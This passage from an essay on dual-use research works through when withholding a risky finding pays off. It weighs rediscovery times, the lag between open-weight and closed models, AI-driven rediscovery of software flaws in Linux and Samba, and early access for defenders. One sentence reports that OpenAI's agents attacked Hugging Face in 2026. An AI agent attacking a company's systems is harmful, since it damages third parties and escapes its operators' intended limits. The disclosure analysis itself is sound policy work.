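A finding stays secret longer when few other people are working on the same problem. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023), Charlie Steiner guessed that about ten people are effectively competing on a given problem relevant to superintelligent AI. He was answering researchers who thought their work would make no difference because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI.

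Steiner's example was robustness, meaning an AI system's ability to cope with unusual inputs. The ICML 2022 conference had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of that subfield. Many of those papers offered quick ways to protect existing products, whereas researchers who take superintelligent AI seriously want a kind of robustness that matters both for aligning such a system and for building it. Steiner therefore counted only about ten of the 50, a figure he called a guesstimate.

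A result is likely to stay secret much longer with ten competing groups than with 50. Suppose each group has a 2% chance of finding the same result in any month. With 50 groups, the chance that at least one finds it that month is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, and the average wait is about 1.6 months. With ten groups, the chance is 18% and the average wait is about 5.5 months.

Ten may be about right for a theory of social instincts written with future AI in mind. It is probably too low for models that predict what people will buy, because advertisers have worked on those for decades. But many advertisers keep their results private, so a lone fraudster may learn nothing from them.

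### How fast others catch up

The best measurements of how quickly others catch up compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers run on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares the two on an index that combines many tests. It found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind, though the lag varies by skill. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

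| Published | What the testers measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber skills (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

By AISI's measurements, open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months on cyber skills through most of 2025. The true gap in general ability may be larger than four months, because *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. But AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models, because its staff made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

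Nobody has measured the lag for persuasion, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. General ability may still be a rough guide, because in the persuasion experiments, more computing in a model's initial training increased persuasiveness more than a profile of the listener did. If so, a company that keeps a persuasive model behind a login might have four to eight months before a fraudster can download something comparable. A comparable model that runs on a home computer could take longer to appear. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

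AI is also changing how quickly people rediscover software flaws. People who find a flaw commonly wait 90 days before publishing it, according to the survey *SoK* (2026). This delay protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now requires anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". Under the kernel's rules, reporters should still leave out the code that triggers the flaw and offer it to maintainers privately. Once a fix is ready, the kernel's developers will normally hold it back for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

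Other maintainers report milder versions of the same problem. Bagnall (2026) estimates in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Samba, a file-sharing program, receives more than one report of perhaps a third of its valid security flaws. Secrecy adds to the work because people who write to a private list can't see what others have sent, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes. Secrets also escape without AI. In May 2026, a developer read a public code change, recognised the flaw behind it and published five days before an agreed date he didn't know about. He told iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that he had not used AI.

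Bagnall's estimate also implies that about two-thirds of Samba's valid flaws had only one finder. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws associated with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, and told them which file to search for each flaw. GPT-5.5 rediscovered two, Claude Opus 4.7 one and Kimi K2 none. Many groups searching for a long time will find more flaws than one model will in a short test, but a capable model can evidently miss some flaws even when told which file to search.

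Rediscovery doesn't always lead to harm. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that attackers exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws whose discovery the company VulnCheck traced to AI in the first half of 2026. But the typical time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

AI will probably shorten secrecy less for findings about people than for software flaws. A computer can test a suspected flaw in seconds, whereas finding out which messages persuade people still requires large trials, unless simulated participants prove good enough to replace real ones. A method that someone could work out through reading and programming alone is easier to rediscover, because AI systems can already help with both.

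### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose another group will rediscover and publish a result in T months, whatever its first discoverers do. Until then, having it public would bring a benefit b and a harm h each month. Restricting it has a fixed cost c, such as staff time and lost chances for outsiders to find mistakes. A delay avoids the monthly harm but also gives up the monthly benefit, so withholding pays only if

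T(h − b) > c

With h = 5, b = 3 and c = 6, withholding gains 2 for each month of delay but has a fixed loss of 6, so it is better than publishing only if rediscovery takes more than three months. If rediscovery takes four months, for example, withholding gains 8 and loses 6. If ten groups each had a 2% monthly chance of rediscovery, the first would succeed after about 5.5 months on average, and withholding would be better. If AI doubled each group's chance to 4%, the average would fall to about three months and withholding would no longer gain anything.

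The disagreement about how long secrecy would last matters only among people who think publication would do more harm than good each month, because anyone who thinks the good is larger should publish regardless.

Giving protectors early private access changes the result, because they can start work while others wait. Suppose banks and consumer agencies can get 2 of the 3 units of monthly benefit from private access, and vetting them raises the fixed cost from 6 to 7. Each month of delay then gives up only 1 unit of benefit, for a net saving of 4 units.

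| Months until rediscovery | Net gain from withholding | Net gain with private access for protectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |

With private access, a two-month delay becomes worthwhile. But if one of the protectors leaks the result after a month, the delay ends then and produces a loss of 3.

Companies already give defenders early access to models that find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use the model. Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 Firefox security flaws in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Early access may not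 explain the whole increase, because Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also describes big improvements in its engineers' techniques for directing AI models.

Software makers gain more from early access than the calculation shows, because a fix can end the harm for everyone who installs it. A bank with early access to a persuasion model could train its staff and look for suspicious payments, but its customers would be as easy to persuade as before. Even in cybersecurity, people disagree about how much access helps defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used an open-weight model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it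 didn't*) calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

The right value of T depends on whose behaviour the researcher takes as given. Suppose other academics would publish in two months, but misusers would need eight months to discover the result themselves. A researcher who expects the academics to publish uses T = 2 and publishes too. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, she would ask what all the academics should do and use T = 8, which makes withholding worth 10. But she can't get that gain alone, because T falls back to 2 if anyone else publishes early.

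The fixed burden also depends on whether the field already has a review process. Suppose that creating the process accounts for 5 of the 6 units and using it for only 1. Delaying a single paper by two months still gives a net loss of 2. Delaying four such papers saves 16 units against a burden of 9, so people who expect many risky papers have a good reason to set norms early.

In practice, h and b are guesses and rarely stay constant from month to month. A researcher may not learn when T has ended, because a platform or a criminal who rediscovers the method has no reason to announce it.

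The formula's largest omission is irreversible harm. It treats publication and withholding as equivalent once somebody else has the result, which is roughly true when that result is a formula or a general method, but false when it is a set of records about individuals. Another company could survey other travellers, but it couldn't rediscover Ruth's past bookings through better research. If the people who hold those records keep them secure, T has no obvious limit, and withholding is better whenever the monthly harm exceeds the benefit. If they publish the records, the harm may last as long as Ruth's priorities stay the same.

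If publication by any group could cause a catastrophe, one group's silence may only postpone it until another group publishes. The delay is most valuable if people use the time to build protections or to persuade the other groups to hold back too.
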